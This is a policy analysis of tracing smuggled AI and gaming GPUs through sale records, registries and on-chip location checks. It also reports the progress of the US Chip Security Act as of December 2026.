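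HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026) reports that the store manager gave a different account, telling the customer that the hardware could be traced by serial number. Niederste-Berg's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* also lists tracing illegally exported cards as one of the aims. Both accounts could be right. The form has no box for the serial number, but if the till scans the number and the shop staples the receipt to the form, the two are still linked.

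If there is no such link, nobody can reliably connect the form to the maker's records, because they have no field in common that identifies the card:

| Record | Identifies the card? | Identifies a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's shipment record | Yes, by serial number | No, only a distributor |
| Micro Center's declaration | Reportedly not | Yes, with an address and sometimes an installation site |
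| Warranty registration or RMA file | Yes, by serial number | Yes |

Suppose Micro Center sells 2,000 RTX 5090s in a season and one of them turns up in Hong Kong. The maker traces the serial number to a distributor, and the distributor traces it to Micro Center. Micro Center has 2,000 signed forms but can't tell which one belongs to the card. The date the card was delivered to a particular store might narrow them to 20. If the forms included serial numbers, Micro Center could find the exact one.

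An investigator could try to match names instead, but this works only when the person who signed the form also registered the card. A later repair request from a stranger in another state would be worth checking against the original declaration, but the names wouldn't match.

To make cards in ready-built PCs traceable, the builder needs to record which card went into which PC. The shop may scan the PC's serial number, but the card inside has its own. Without the builder's record, once a smuggler removes the card, investigators can't use its serial number to trace it to the sale.

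The form has some value even without a serial number. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, and a signed promise not to export makes it hard for a defendant to plead ignorance. It may also discourage people from buying for a smuggler. Commenters cited by TechSpot claim that Micro Center won't sell an RTX 5090 to anyone who has already bought one there. If so, a smuggler who wants 75 cards has to recruit 75 people with driving licences or go to other shops.

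### Cheaper improvements to the records

The simplest change would be to require shops to record the serial number of every controlled card with the buyer's name. In the earlier illustration, only about 20% of traces reached a buyer, because shops could name just 30% of their buyers. If shops could name 95%, about 63% of traces would succeed. If distributors could also name the shop for 95% of cards instead of 70%, about 86% would succeed.

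The cost would be modest. If a country sold a million such cards and each sale took ten extra minutes, the paperwork would take about 167,000 hours, or $5 million at $30 an hour. TechSpot puts the usual price of an RTX 5090 at more than $7,000, so the cards would be worth over $7 billion and the paperwork would add less than 0.1% to their cost.

A US law would also have to give shops a way to object before officials inspect the records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the request before they complied. Keeping the lists at the shops and requiring a subpoena for each trace would avoid that problem without creating one large database for thieves to steal.

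A record of a graphics card's first sale doesn't show who owns it after it is resold. Many countries require car sellers to report the transfer, and sellers comply partly because they'd otherwise receive the new owner's fines. Sellers of used graphics cards have no comparable reason to report a sale. A maker could encourage buyers to register instead, without any new law, by transferring the warranty to second owners who do, as EVGA did. Honest second-hand buyers would then update the records for their own benefit, but buyers in Shenzhen would not unless the warranty also covered them.

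Makers could support estimates by publishing counts without names. The two-list method needs only the length of each list and the number of entries that appear on both, which each maker can calculate privately. Makers could also publish the number of cards shipped and the number of repair requests refused as out of region, which would make the counts considerably more useful at almost no cost.

Truly anonymous totals fall outside the GDPR, but a count of one card in a village may identify its owner, so makers would have to merge small areas. Makers can break competition law by exchanging recent sales figures with rivals, which is a reason to send the figures to a government agency or an independent body that publishes only the combined total.

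### A registry compared with location checks

A chip registry would be an official list of AI chips, their owners and their locations, updated at every transfer. It would improve on warranty records because every owner would have to be listed. If a company failed to report, its entry would be overdue, and an inspector who found an unlisted card could act without first proving how it got there.

Inspectors could check a registry cheaply by sampling. If an owner has lost or sold a share p of its registered chips, and an inspector picks s of them at random and asks to see each one, the chance of finding at least one missing is

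1 − (1 − p)^s

Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 5% of them. An inspector who checks 59 serial numbers has a 95% chance of discovering this. If the company sold only 1%, the inspector would need to check 299 for the same chance. The company mustn't know in advance which chips the inspector will pick, or it could borrow them back for the inspection.

The registry's main weakness is unregistered hardware. Millions of gaming cards are already in private hands, and smugglers won't register theirs voluntarily. A registry limited to data-centre GPUs would be much easier to run, because they have fewer owners, who already deal with server makers, but it would miss the rooms full of RTX 5090s.

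On-chip location verification would show roughly where a chip is without relying on paperwork. In the most discussed version, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, that would rule out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away.

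A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because congestion or a roundabout route could also cause the delay. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't locate one that has gone missing. A chip that stops replying is still a warning sign, though. The signing key is in the GPU, so unlike a printed serial number, it would still identify the GPU after a move to another board. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. It's less clear how well the method would work on gaming cards, which may lack suitable keys and are often in computers that are switched off.

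| Option | Cost | Coverage | Intrusiveness | A silent owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing after-sale records | Almost none | First shipments good, later locations poor | Low for one card, high for bulk searches | Goes unnoticed |
| Serial number and buyer recorded at sale | Minutes per sale | New cards, up to the first buyer | Moderate, since every buyer gives a name | Goes unnoticed after the sale |
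| Counts without names | Very low | Only cards already in the records | Very low | Goes unnoticed |
| Chip registry | Staff, inspections and work for every owner | Good for data centres, doubtful for gaming cards | High, because it lists owners and addresses | Has an overdue entry |
| On-chip location checks | Engineering, servers and security testing | Chips that support it and are online | Rough location, but repeated | Causes an alarm |

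For gaming cards, recording serial numbers at sale looks like the best value, because it strengthens the weakest step in a trace and shops already have most of the equipment. For data-centre GPUs, a registry or location checks would add much more, because an owner's failure to report or respond would itself be evidence. The older records would still be useful, since a registry has to start from a list of serial numbers, which the makers have.

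### US chip-security legislation in December 2026

The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, allows methods other than tracking built into the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepts periodic audits at the buyer's site, certifications by an American company that it still controls the chips, timed location checks, or another method that the Commerce Department approves. An audit would compare the machines in a building with a supplier's list of serial numbers, so the act could make after-sale records more important.

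The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on covered chips that go abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is slow, and that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without making them random or short-notice, so an owner could move hardware before the inspectors arrive. The second objection is serious because the sampling calculation works only if the owner can't prepare. Commerce could still fix this problem with strict inspection rules.

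Opponents worry more about the location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that these checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill can't be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing (a block on using a chip outside a set area). That answers the fear that the US government could turn chips off remotely, but it doesn't show that the added software will be free of bugs.

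The industry has also disputed whether the checks are feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could implement it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, but its later behaviour fits Foster's account. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

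Supporters have spent months trying to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a chip-security amendment to the House bill. The amendment would start with an assessment of possible mechanisms and incentives for the industry to adopt them. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by Senator Banks's office in July, said the Senate's version would include the act and two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking tools.

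On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the endorsement significant, and Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of 4 December, none of these requirements was law. Negotiators had not released the final defence bill, and both chambers still had to pass it before the president could sign it.

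Even if the act passes, it may do little about the RTX 5090s that Americans buy in shops. Whether it covers gaming cards will depend on how the final text defines a covered product. The March version applies to chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, and a card sold in California hasn't been exported yet. A smuggler who buys one won't add a location mechanism before taking it out of the country. Unless makers build the mechanism into every card they sell, evidence of where such a card is will still come from its serial number and the shop's records.
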